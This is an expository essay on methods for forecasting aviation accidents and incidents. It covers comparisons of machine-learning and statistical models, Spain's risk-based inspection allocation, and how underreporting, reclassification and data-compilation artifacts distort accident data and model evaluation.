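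In *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026) cover 175 studies, 14 of them on accident prevention and prediction. They conclude that hybrid models "generally yielded a higher level of accuracy". The most common hybrid joins convolutional layers to an LSTM. Most of their examples of it classify the mental state or performance of pilots and controllers, often from brain signals, and only one belongs to their accident-analysis group. A hybrid's success with thousands of brain-signal readings per second is weak evidence that it would forecast accidents well from a series of 20 annual totals.

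The selection rules also limit what this review can show, because every study had to include at least one artificial-intelligence model. A paper that used only exponential smoothing or Poisson regression would not qualify. The support vector machine was the most common conventional model, appearing in 29 studies, and Yiu and colleagues explain that researchers often use it as a baseline because it needs little computing power. A model that beats this baseline has outperformed another learning algorithm, but the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than a simple statistical forecast.

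Counting how often each type of method wins across published papers would not be a fair comparison. The studies use different data, outcomes and scores. Researchers also rarely publish a new method that lost to its baseline, so one type can win in most papers because most papers propose a new method of that type.

Forecasting competitions provide better-controlled evidence, although from other fields. The organisers give every team the same data and keep the outcomes hidden. The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mainly of statistical methods. The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network, while all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than a simple average of three smoothing methods. Machine learning did much better in the M5 competition of 2020, which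 used about 42,000 related series of Walmart sales. The winning team combined gradient-boosted trees and beat the best standard benchmark by about 22%. The gains were much smaller for individual products in individual stores, where many daily counts are zero. Combinations did well in both competitions, but accident forecasters have nothing like M5's thousands of related series, or its data on prices and promotions to help explain changes in sales.

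### Warning time, explanation and data

A forecast is useful only if it arrives in time to act on, so researchers can compare flight-risk models at the same warning time and the same number of false alarms per 1,000 flights. Otherwise, a model that warns ten seconds before a hard landing may score better than one that warns two minutes before, although only the second gives the crew time to correct the approach calmly. Yiu and colleagues point out that many models performed well on stored data but made no allowance for the time needed to clean and synchronise live signals. Agencies face similar delays. If occurrence reports take three months to process, a "one-month-ahead" forecast has to predict four months beyond the latest processed data.

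Methods also differ in how easily people can understand their forecasts. The few weights and coefficients in exponential smoothing or a Poisson regression are easy to interpret. For more complex models, aviation researchers most often use SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

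Suppose the average predicted risk is 1%. Knowing only that the wind is strong raises it to 3%, knowing only that the runway is wet raises it to 2%, and knowing both raises it to 6%. Wind adds 2 points if revealed first and 4 if revealed second, so its contribution is the average, 3 points. The wet runway adds 1 or 3, so its contribution is 2. The two contributions add up to the full 5-point rise from 1% to 6%.

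Twenty inputs can be combined in about a million ways, and Yiu and colleagues report that most studies apply SHAP only to a small sample because of the computing time. They also note that SHAP shows which inputs influenced the output but not how the model reached it. A large contribution does not show that an input causes the outcome, as with the late flaps on fast approaches.

Even an accurate method can be unusable if the data it needs are unavailable. A Poisson-gamma model needs only counts and traffic figures, which most national agencies have. A model of unstable approaches needs flight recordings, which airlines usually keep confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. Yiu and colleagues found that most accident-analysis studies used NTSB reports because they are comprehensive and easy to obtain. In 40 of the 175 studies, the researchers said that future work needed larger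 or more varied data.

### Value for decisions

The most accurate forecast does not always lead to the best decision. Suppose three airlines can expect 20, 12 and 11 incidents next year, and a regulator has one inspection team that would prevent 10% of the incidents at the airline it visits.

| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents | 20 | 12 | 11 | |
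| First method | 26 | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| Second method | 14 | 15 | 11 | 15 |

The second method has the lower error, but a team that follows it goes to B and prevents 1.2 incidents, whereas a team that follows the first method goes to A and prevents 2. If both methods had ranked A first, the difference in accuracy would not have affected the decision.

Simulation can test decisions directly. *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) compares ways of assigning five safety observers to work areas, including random assignment. It simulates each method 100 times from the same starting conditions and measures the expected loss and the chance of a very bad outcome. Researchers can repeat such a test as often as they like, unlike a test on real accidents. But the model assumes that observing unsafe behaviour improves safety by a set amount, so it cannot show whether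 observation does so in practice.

#### Spain's allocation of inspections

Spain's aviation safety agency, AESA, has used forecasts for this purpose in a system called RIMAS, developed with the Spanish Royal Academy of Sciences. Ríos, Alfaro and Gómez (2015), in *A framework for risk management in aviation safety at state level*, describe the steps:

1. Forecast how many incidents of each type will happen and how severe they will be.
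2. Simulate many possible years and add up the cost of the incidents under several ways of spending the safety budget.
3. Fit an equation that relates the spending to the simulated cost.
4. Use the equation to find the best way to spend the available budget.

*Safer Skies over Spain* (Elvira, Bernal and colleagues, 2020) reports that AESA uses a non-linear optimisation model to allocate inspections. Experts then screen the proposals, and politicians make the final decision.

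To allocate inspections well, the agency needs good forecasts, but it also needs to know how much an extra inspection would reduce each type of incident. Bird strikes, for example, may be common and costly, but inspecting airlines would prevent few of them.

In an early example, Ríos and colleagues forecast one type of incident in Spain. Their basic model predicted 130 incidents for 2009, 100.5 for 2010 and 136.4 for 2011, while the recorded counts were 101, 176 and 140. The model missed by about 75 in 2010 and 4 in 2011, whereas repeating the previous year's count would have missed by 75 and 36. Two years are too few to show that the model was better. The later comparison on wind shear was broader, but it measured forecast accuracy, not the effect on inspections.

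The claimed benefits are large but inconsistent. Elvira and colleagues write that the system led to a major improvement in safety, and cite the agency's estimate that it saves about 800 million euros a year in "equivalent safety costs". *2019 Edelman Finalist Spanish Aviation Safety & Security Agency (AESA)*, a page from INFORMS, the operations-research society that runs the Edelman award, lists a 25% reduction worth nearly $230 million a year. At 2019 exchange rates, the first figure is about four times the second.

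If $230 million is 25% of the annual cost, the total is about $920 million, or roughly 820 million euros. The abstract's 800 million may therefore be the total cost of safety events, mislabeled as the saving. The two estimates could also cover different years or different kinds of cost.

Neither figure is strong evidence that better forecasts made flying safer. Both rest on the agency's own estimates, and two of the paper's seven authors worked there. According to INFORMS (2019), the system aimed to reduce consequences including deaths, injuries, cancellations and destroyed aircraft. If an analyst values a life at 2 million euros, one crash with 150 deaths costs 300 million euros, more than the full $230 million. Comparing recorded costs before and after the system began could therefore produce a large apparent saving just because no airliner crashed in the later period. If the agency instead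 calculated the savings from its simulations, they depend on the effect it assumed inspections would have.

A stronger test would compare the new allocation with a simple one over the same period. AESA could list the operators it would inspect using the full model and those it would inspect using last year's incident rates. Operators on both lists cannot be used to compare the two methods. Among those on only one list, the agency could choose at random which to inspect, then compare how many serious problems inspectors found at operators from each list. This could show within a year or two whether inspectors find more problems when the agency uses the model, because inspection findings are far more common than accidents. If it left some operators on each list uninspected, the agency could also measure whether inspections reduce later incidents.

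## Reporting bias in accident data

Even a comparison that treats every method equally can favour the wrong one, because researchers score forecasts against recorded occurrences, and many occurrences never enter a record. The expected number in a database is

recorded count = flights × true rate × reporting probability,

where the reporting probability is the chance that an occurrence of a given kind enters the record.

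The chance that an event is recorded in the right category depends on several steps. Suppose people or instruments notice 80% of one kind of event, crews report half of those, and the authority files 85% of the reports in the right category. That category then contains 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 34% of the events. If this share were the same everywhere and in every year, the hazard would look smaller than it is, but trends and comparisons would still be sound. Reporting bias arises when the share differs between years, places or kinds of event.

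### Noticing and reporting an event

Better detection can raise an airport's recorded incursion rate even when the airport has become safer. In the study of US runway incursions, Kolomiiets points out that surveillance of runways and taxiways reduces the risk of incursions but also raises the chance of detecting minor ones. Suppose an airport has 40 incursions a year and detects 60% of them, so it records 24. New radar prevents a fifth of the incursions, which leaves 32, and raises detection to 90%. The airport now records about 29, a 20% increase, although the true number has fallen by 20%.

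Comparing pilots' reports with flight recordings gives the most direct evidence on unreported events. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, in *Accidents*, studied 123,140 flights by a major European airline between 2019 and 2021. The airline's monitoring program flagged 3,702 events, such as excessive speed or a warning of nearby terrain. Pilots filed safety reports on 398 of them.

| Possible precursor of | Events in flight data | Reported by pilots | Share reported |
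|---|---|---|---|
| Runway excursion | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Flying a sound aircraft into the ground | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| All | 3,702 | 398 | 10.8% |

Runway-excursion precursors outnumber mid-air-collision precursors by 13 to 1 in the airline's flight data, but the two are almost equally common in its pilots' reports. An analyst who had only the reports would greatly underestimate how much more common runway-excursion precursors are.

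Reporting rules explain part of the difference. Pilots must report an instruction from the collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. Before the pandemic, these instructions made up 49% of the mid-air-collision precursors, and pilots reported 55% of all the precursors. Those figures are consistent with pilots reporting every mandatory event and about one in eight of the others.

The audit cannot separate events that pilots failed to notice from events they chose not to report. Nichanian and colleagues suggest that crews recognise an outside threat, such as another aircraft, more easily than a high rate of descent on their own approach. They also cite Sieberichs and Kluge, who found that pilots are more willing to report problems with weather, procedures or equipment than their own errors.

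Self-selection affects any voluntary reporting system, including NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Suppose crew errors cause 600 events and equipment faults cause 400. If pilots report 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, the database contains 60 crew errors and 120 equipment faults. Equipment then seems to cause 67% of events instead of 40%, and collecting more reports at the same rates would not correct the figure.

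*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that the number of reports depended on the type of error behind the incident. Reports alone cannot show whether pilots make some errors less often or just report them less often. The flight-data audit avoids this ambiguity because it also counts unreported events.

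Interviews help explain why people don't report incidents, but they cannot show how many go unreported. Kolomiiets cites work by Kioulepoglou and colleagues (2025), who interviewed pilots operating in Greece and heard about fear of blame, stigma and harm to careers. In a Reuters story by Barrington, the pilots' federation IFALPA also attributes unreported incidents to fear. *Investigating Reporting Culture*, another interview study, describes concern at Britain's aviation regulator and pilots' union that some types of occurrence are under-reported. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, writes that voluntary reporting depends on staff believing that a report will get a meaningful response. Fear and distrust probably vary between airlines and countries, so a low rate of reported incidents may reflect either safe flying or crews' fear of reporting.

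Accidents can also change how much people report. Kolomiiets cites a 2021 study of US commercial aviation by Gao and colleagues, who found that accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reports, meaning that past accident numbers and past reports together predict later reports better than past reports alone. Suppose an airline has 100 incidents a month, and a well-publicised crash elsewhere raises the share that staff report from 20% to 30%. Reports would rise from 20 to 30 a month, and a model that treats reports as a precursor of accidents would raise its accident forecast, although the danger had not changed.

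### Classification

Accident and incident counts can change when an authority redefines an event. In fiscal year 2008 the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion, which reclassified many events it had called "surface incidents" as incursions in the two least serious categories. Kolomiiets extends the airport model back to 2002 and estimates that the change multiplied the recorded rate by 2.2 (90% interval 1.8 to 2.6). If the true risk had stayed constant from 2002 to 2024, this change alone would make a fitted exponential trend rise by about 4% a year.

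When reporting changes, forecasters can add a term that shifts the expected level from that year on. Estimating the shift reliably requires real data from before and after the change. An earlier version of the model estimated the shift at 4.8 instead of 2.2 because it included 2000 and 2001, for which the file had no incursion records, and treated the missing data as zero incursions. Even with good data, the estimated shift also includes any real change in risk that happened in the same year.

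Changes in how events are coded are easy to overlook. The FAA labelled controllers' mistakes "operational errors" until 2011 and "operational incidents" from 2012. A count of only the newer label would jump in 2012, although the total for both labels fell from 308 to 217.

Incomplete coding also affects the 2017 peak in the national rate. The file has no standard type code for 311 incursions in 2016 and 333 in 2017, compared with at most 53 in any other year. Excluding these incursions would lower the 2017 rate from 47.5 to 41.2 per million operations and remove more than two-fifths of the rise since 2015. The file does not show whether they were ordinary incursions that staff failed to code or events that the FAA would not have recorded in other years.

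### Investigation and publication

Many databases take their details from official investigations. ICAO's Annex 13 requires states to investigate accidents, and also serious incidents if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. States may therefore never investigate a near-collision between two light aircraft, even if a pilot reports it. States should publish the final report within 12 months if possible and issue a statement each year until they do.

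Accident investigation reports often take more than a year to publish. IATA (2023) found that only 96 of 214 investigations of accidents from 2018 to 2022 met the requirements. Thirty-one reports came out within a year of the accident, and 58 took between one and three years.

The share of accidents with a final report rises over time. IATA (2024) put it at less than 49% for accidents from 2018 to 2023. A year later, *Driving Safety*, a paper by IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA (the trade bodies for airlines and aircraft makers, and the pilots' federation), put it at 57% of 269 accidents. IFALPA's *Infographic* (2026) reports 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023. The three groups of accidents are not identical, but the increase suggests that some of the missing reports are delayed rather than never published.

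The 43% of airline accidents without a final report can still be counted in the totals, because an accident can enter a database through a preliminary report or a news story. The missing reports matter more for models that learn from narratives or official causes. In a file of final reports, the latest years will always be incomplete. If 40 accidents happened every year and the timing matched IATA's 2023 figures, the file would contain about 6 reports on accidents a year old and 17 on accidents three years old. A forecaster who ignored the delay would mistake this difference for a steep decline in accidents.

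Unpublished reports are also concentrated in certain places. IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA attribute this to uneven compliance and limited capacity, and cite ICAO audits that found some states short of money, expertise and trained investigators. If two regions each have 100 accidents, and one publishes 90 reports while the other publishes 20, a text model trained on all 110 reports gets 82% of its examples from the first region. Test data drawn from the same reports would have the same imbalance, so the model could score well overall and still work poorly in the second region.

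### Compiling records from many countries

Combining national files fills some gaps but introduces new distortions. The FlightFinder corpus draws on 128 source files, but four NTSB exports supply 60.8% of its source records. Britain's authority, the next largest contributor among national authorities, supplies 2.3%. Kolomiiets therefore describes the corpus as a US dataset with substantial international coverage. Giving the other countries more weight would not solve the problem, because events that were never published would still be missing.

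Some of the largest movements in the corpus come from the way it was assembled:

| Feature of the corpus | Apparent meaning | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5,932 occurrences in the 1950s, 39,557 in the 1960s | accidents rose nearly sevenfold | an NTSB archive begins in 1962 |
| 45,305 US occurrences in the 1970s, 536 in the 2010s | accidents almost vanished in the US | the corpus's import of the current NTSB file omits the country |
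| 99.2% of occurrences classed as accidents | incidents are very rare | the software labels any class it does not recognise "accident" |
| 21% of occurrences classed as fatal | the other 79% were not fatal | severity is unknown for 75% |

A model that fit the first two patterns very well would have learned when files begin and which fields they contain. The number of events is also uncertain. One collision can count twice because each aircraft involved has its own entry. A filter applied to three of the sources can also merge two non-fatal accidents that involved the same aircraft model on the same day.

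The lack of exposure data makes the other defects harder to detect, because an analyst cannot check whether a rise in occurrences matched a rise in flying. Dividing the corpus's totals by the world's scheduled flights would not give a valid rate, since most of the national files include many private flights. Kolomiiets also cites Oster and colleagues, who found that traffic data are missing for many of the airlines that have fatal accidents. An average rate calculated without those airlines could be too low.

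News coverage influences which accidents compilers find. About a fifth of the occurrences in the corpus come only from compilations such as the Aviation Safety Network, which rely partly on press reports. Kolomiiets cites van der Meer and colleagues, who found that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while these accidents became less frequent. If yearly accidents fell from 100 to 60 while the share that reached a compilation rose from 60% to 90%, the number in the compilation would fall from 60 to 54, a drop of 10% when the actual drop was 40%.

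The European Central Repository has better data, but outside researchers cannot obtain the individual records. It holds about 2.3 million occurrences from 65 authorities, eight times as many as the corpus.

### How reporting can reverse a ranking

Suppose 200 events happen every year, and the share that people report rises over four years from 50% to 80% in equal steps. The recorded counts are then 100, 120, 140 and 160. Averaging the first three years gives a forecast of 120 for the fourth, which is 40 too low. Fitting a straight line to the same three years gives 160, which matches the recorded count even though the hazard never changed.

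The result holds when counts also vary by chance. If the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean 200, the expected RMSEs for the fourth year are:

| Forecast | Every event reported | Reporting rises from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first three years | 16 | 42 |
| Straight-line trend | 26 | 22 |

With complete records, the average is the better method because the line follows random scatter. When reporting improves, the line is clearly better. A researcher who saw only the second column would conclude that the hazard was growing by about 20 events a year. The line would predict 180, 200 and 220 events for the next three years, and the last figure is higher than the number of events that actually happen.

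Whether the trend model is the better choice depends on the purpose of the forecast. An agency that wants to know how many reports its staff will have to process should forecast recorded events, including the effect of changes in reporting. An agency deciding whether to spend more on preventing the hazard needs the true rate. Most comparisons of methods use recorded counts without stating the purpose of the forecast.

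Letting the rate vary over time may have improved the Spanish wind-shear forecasts partly because the model could then follow changes in how pilots report. A new reporting law can therefore change whether a flexible or a rigid model forecasts better, even if pilots fly exactly as before.

Reporting affects severity classifiers by changing the mix of accidents and incidents in the data. Suppose 10 accidents and 990 incidents happen, and a database contains all the accidents but only 40% of the incidents. Accidents then make up 10 of the 406 recorded events, or about 2.5%, instead of the true 1%. A model that is perfectly calibrated on the database will overstate the chance that an event is an accident by a factor of about 2.5. Precision is overstated too. A classifier that finds 8 of the 10 accidents and wrongly flags 5% of incidents has a precision of 29% on the database but only 14% on all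 1,000 events.

If reporting depended only on severity, an analyst who knew both reporting probabilities could correct the model's output:

true odds = recorded odds × (incident reporting probability ÷ accident reporting probability).

In the example, multiplying the recorded odds by 0.4 brings the probability back to 1%. The model would still rank events in the same order, so its ROC area would not change.

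Reporting bias affects the ROC area when reporting depends on the model's inputs as well as on severity. Suppose two airlines each have 10 accidents and 1,000 incidents, and both report every accident, but the first reports 80% of its incidents and the second 20%. Accidents then make up 1.2% of the first airline's records and 4.8% of the second's. A classifier that uses only the airline's name gets an ROC area of 0.65 on these records. On complete data it would get 0.50, because the name carries no information about severity. A random forest with hundreds of inputs has more chances to find such patterns than a simple regression, and they would raise its score on hold-out data from the same file.

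Differences between national databases can also bias a model. Accidents made up 92% of the events in the US NTSB data that Sharma and colleagues used, but about 13% in the Australian data that Nanyonga and colleagues used. A model trained on both could separate accidents from incidents fairly well just from the country each record came from.

### Estimating what is missing

#### A reporting probability for each severity

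Flores and colleagues outline a version of their count model in which each of the five severity classes has its own reporting probability. For class i, the number of recorded events has a Poisson distribution with

mean = λ × pᵢ × rᵢ,

where λ is the expected number of events of all classes, pᵢ is the share in class i and rᵢ is the reporting probability. They set r at 1 for accidents and close to 1 for serious incidents, and assume that it falls as events become less serious. Experts describe what they believe about each uncertain r with a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1. The model then estimates the true number of events by adding to the recorded count a Poisson number with mean λ × pᵢ × (1 − rᵢ).

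The counts depend only on the product of the three terms. A class with 300 true events and a reporting probability of 0.4 has an expected count of 120, the same as a class with 150 true events and a probability of 0.8. The number of true events and the reporting probability are therefore not identifiable, meaning they cannot be estimated separately from the counts alone.

The mathematics shows how little the counts contribute. Let m = λpᵢ be the expected number of true events in one class and z the number recorded. If the forecaster starts with no information about m, using a prior proportional to 1/m as Flores and colleagues do for λ, then averaging the likelihood over every possible m gives

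∫ (1/m) × (mr)^z × e^(−mr) dm = Γ(z),

which does not contain r. The data therefore leave the experts' beliefs about the reporting probability exactly where they were. Suppose the file has 120 events. Experts who put r at about 0.8, with the weight of ten cases, get an estimate of 154 true events. Experts who put it at about 0.4 with the same weight get 360. Collecting more reports of the same kind would never bring the two groups closer together in percentage terms.

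Flores and colleagues estimate how many incidents go unreported by assuming that the share of events at each severity level is known. Since accidents are fully reported, their number then gives the total number of events. If accidents are 1% of all events and 10 accidents happened, there were about 1,000 events, including 990 incidents, so a file with 396 incidents contains about 40% of them. But the true shares are hard to know without complete records, and there are often too few accidents for a precise estimate. Spain recorded one wind-shear accident in nine years, which is compatible with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6.

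The same Spanish file has 2,874 wind-shear occurrences in the second-mildest class and 145 in the mildest. These counts fit two explanations. Wind shear with no effect on safety may be rare, or it may be as common as wind shear in the class above, with pilots reporting it at only about 5% of the rate.

The assumption that less severe events are reported less often may also fail. Nichanian and colleagues grouped events by a severity index that the airline calculates from flight data. Pilots reported 13.6% of events with an index below 25, 5.6% of those from 25 to 49, 11.2% of those from 50 to 74 and 19.9% of the most severe. The mildest events were reported more often than those in the next two groups because they included many of the traffic conflicts that pilots report most often. The index differs from ICAO's severity classes, but the pattern shows that a reporting rule can affect how often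 pilots report events more than severity does.

#### Borrowing information from similar places

Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, describe the same problem for any reported count and add two assumptions to solve it. Places that resemble each other should have similar reporting probabilities, and true counts should follow a regression on known features of each place. With u for the logarithm of a place's true count and v for the logarithm of its reporting probability, their method minimises

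½ Σ(log reported count − u − v)² + λ₁ Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ(u − regression prediction)².

The weight wᵢⱼ is large when places i and j are alike, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two assumptions. For runway incursions, an analyst might treat airports with the same surveillance equipment as alike.

This can help separate a place with few events from one with poor reporting, but it does not easily give the overall level of events or reporting. Doubling every true count and halving every reporting probability leaves the first two terms unchanged, and the third as well if the regression includes a constant, as most do. Wu and colleagues need an extra condition to rule this out. They tested the method on real data from emergency calls in Atlanta and reports of vaccine side effects, so its value for aviation is unknown.

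#### Capture-recapture

Two separate lists of the same events can reveal how many are missing from both. If one list has n₁ events, the other has n₂, and m appear on both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose a regulator has 300 reports, an airline association has 200, and 120 events are on both lists. The regulator's list therefore includes 60% of the association's events. If it also includes 60% of all other events, the total is 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. The two lists together contain 380 events, so another 120 are on neither list.

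Capture-recapture estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two lists. It assumes that being on one list does not change an event's chance of being on the other. This assumption usually fails because serious events are more likely to be on both lists. Suppose there are 100 serious events, each with a 90% chance of being on each list, and 400 minor ones with a 30% chance. On average, each list has 210 events and 117 are on both, which gives an estimate of 377 instead of 500. Estimating serious and minor events separately gives the correct totals, but only if severity is the only thing that affects both lists. No calculation from the lists can recover events that nobody noticed, because they had no chance of being on either list.

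Analysts also need to match events across the lists accurately. In the first example, missing 12 of the 120 shared events would raise the estimate from 500 to 556. The FlightFinder corpus is particularly prone to this error because its linking rules tend to keep doubtful pairs separate. Kolomiiets did not measure how many duplicates remain.

Kolomiiets planned a capture-recapture estimate using the Aviation Safety Network and a second global compilation, but abandoned it because the corpus already contains both. If every event on the second list is also on the first, then m = n₂ and the formula returns N = n₁, as if nothing were missing. A more elaborate model can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but it cannot correct for comparing a corpus with a list it already includes. Only about 4% of the occurrences in the corpus come from more than one source, and many of those sources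 are rewrites of the same official report.

#### Using only severe events

The simplest precaution is to forecast only fatal accidents or destroyed aircraft, which are hard to overlook or conceal. This reduces reporting bias, but the counts are much smaller and so vary more by chance, by 32% at 10 fatal accidents a year compared with 3% at 1,000 recorded incidents. A rise in the share of incidents reported from 50% to 60% would raise the incident count by 20%, which is still less than the chance variation in a single year's fatal accidents. Over ten years, however, the chance variation in the average number of fatal accidents falls to 10%, while the 20% distortion in the incident count remains.

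Severe events may also have different causes from mild ones, as seems to be the case with US runway incursions, so a forecast of one is not a reliable substitute for a forecast of the other.

Even a small number of severe events can help show whether a rise in reports reflects a rise in danger. Spain's recorded rate of wind-shear occurrences was 3.6 times as high in 2016–2018 as in 2010–2012, but the number in the three most serious classes fell from 10 to 6. If those classes were fully reported and the hazard had grown by a factor of 3.6 at every level of severity, a drop at least this large would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 times. The higher rate therefore probably reflects either much better reporting of minor wind shear or an increase in mild wind shear alone, but these counts cannot show which.

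#### Audits against flight data

Because an audit measures the reporting probability, it removes the identifiability problem for the events it covers. The European airline's pilots reported 101 of 2,327 runway-excursion precursors, or about one in every 23. Allowing for chance, the ratio is between about one in 19 and one in 28. In the model of Flores and colleagues, the counts of 101 reported and 2,226 unreported events could replace the experts' beta distribution.

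A correction factor can go out of date quickly. At the same airline, pilots reported 13% of loss-of-control precursors before the pandemic and 36% in the last of the study's three periods. An analyst who applied the pre-pandemic factor of 7.6 to the 21 reports from the last period would estimate 159 events, but the flight data contain only 58. Nichanian and colleagues see the higher reporting rate as a possible sign of better feedback from pilots, but anyone using the old factor would mistake it for a growing hazard.

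The share of events that pilots report also varies within an airline. Pilots reported 15.9% of events on long-haul aircraft and 9.6% on short-haul aircraft. Nichanian and colleagues describe this difference as not significant, but based on their counts, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about two times in a million if the events were independent. Different kinds of event on the two fleets might explain the gap, but an analyst comparing raw reports would still overestimate how much trouble long-haul flights have relative to short-haul ones.

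Flight data are also incomplete. The monitoring program detects only events defined by a limit on a recorded variable, so it can detect a fast approach but not a misunderstood clearance or a tired crew. What counts as an event also depends on the program's thresholds, and many of the 3,304 unreported events may have seemed to pilots too minor to report. Correcting for underreporting nationally would require recordings from many airlines, matched to their pilots' reports and repeated every year or so. If the reporting probability is near 10%, estimating it to within about a tenth of its value requires about 3,600 events, roughly what this one airline collected in two years. Small operators and private pilots, who account for most of the accidents in the NTSB's files, seldom have such recordings.
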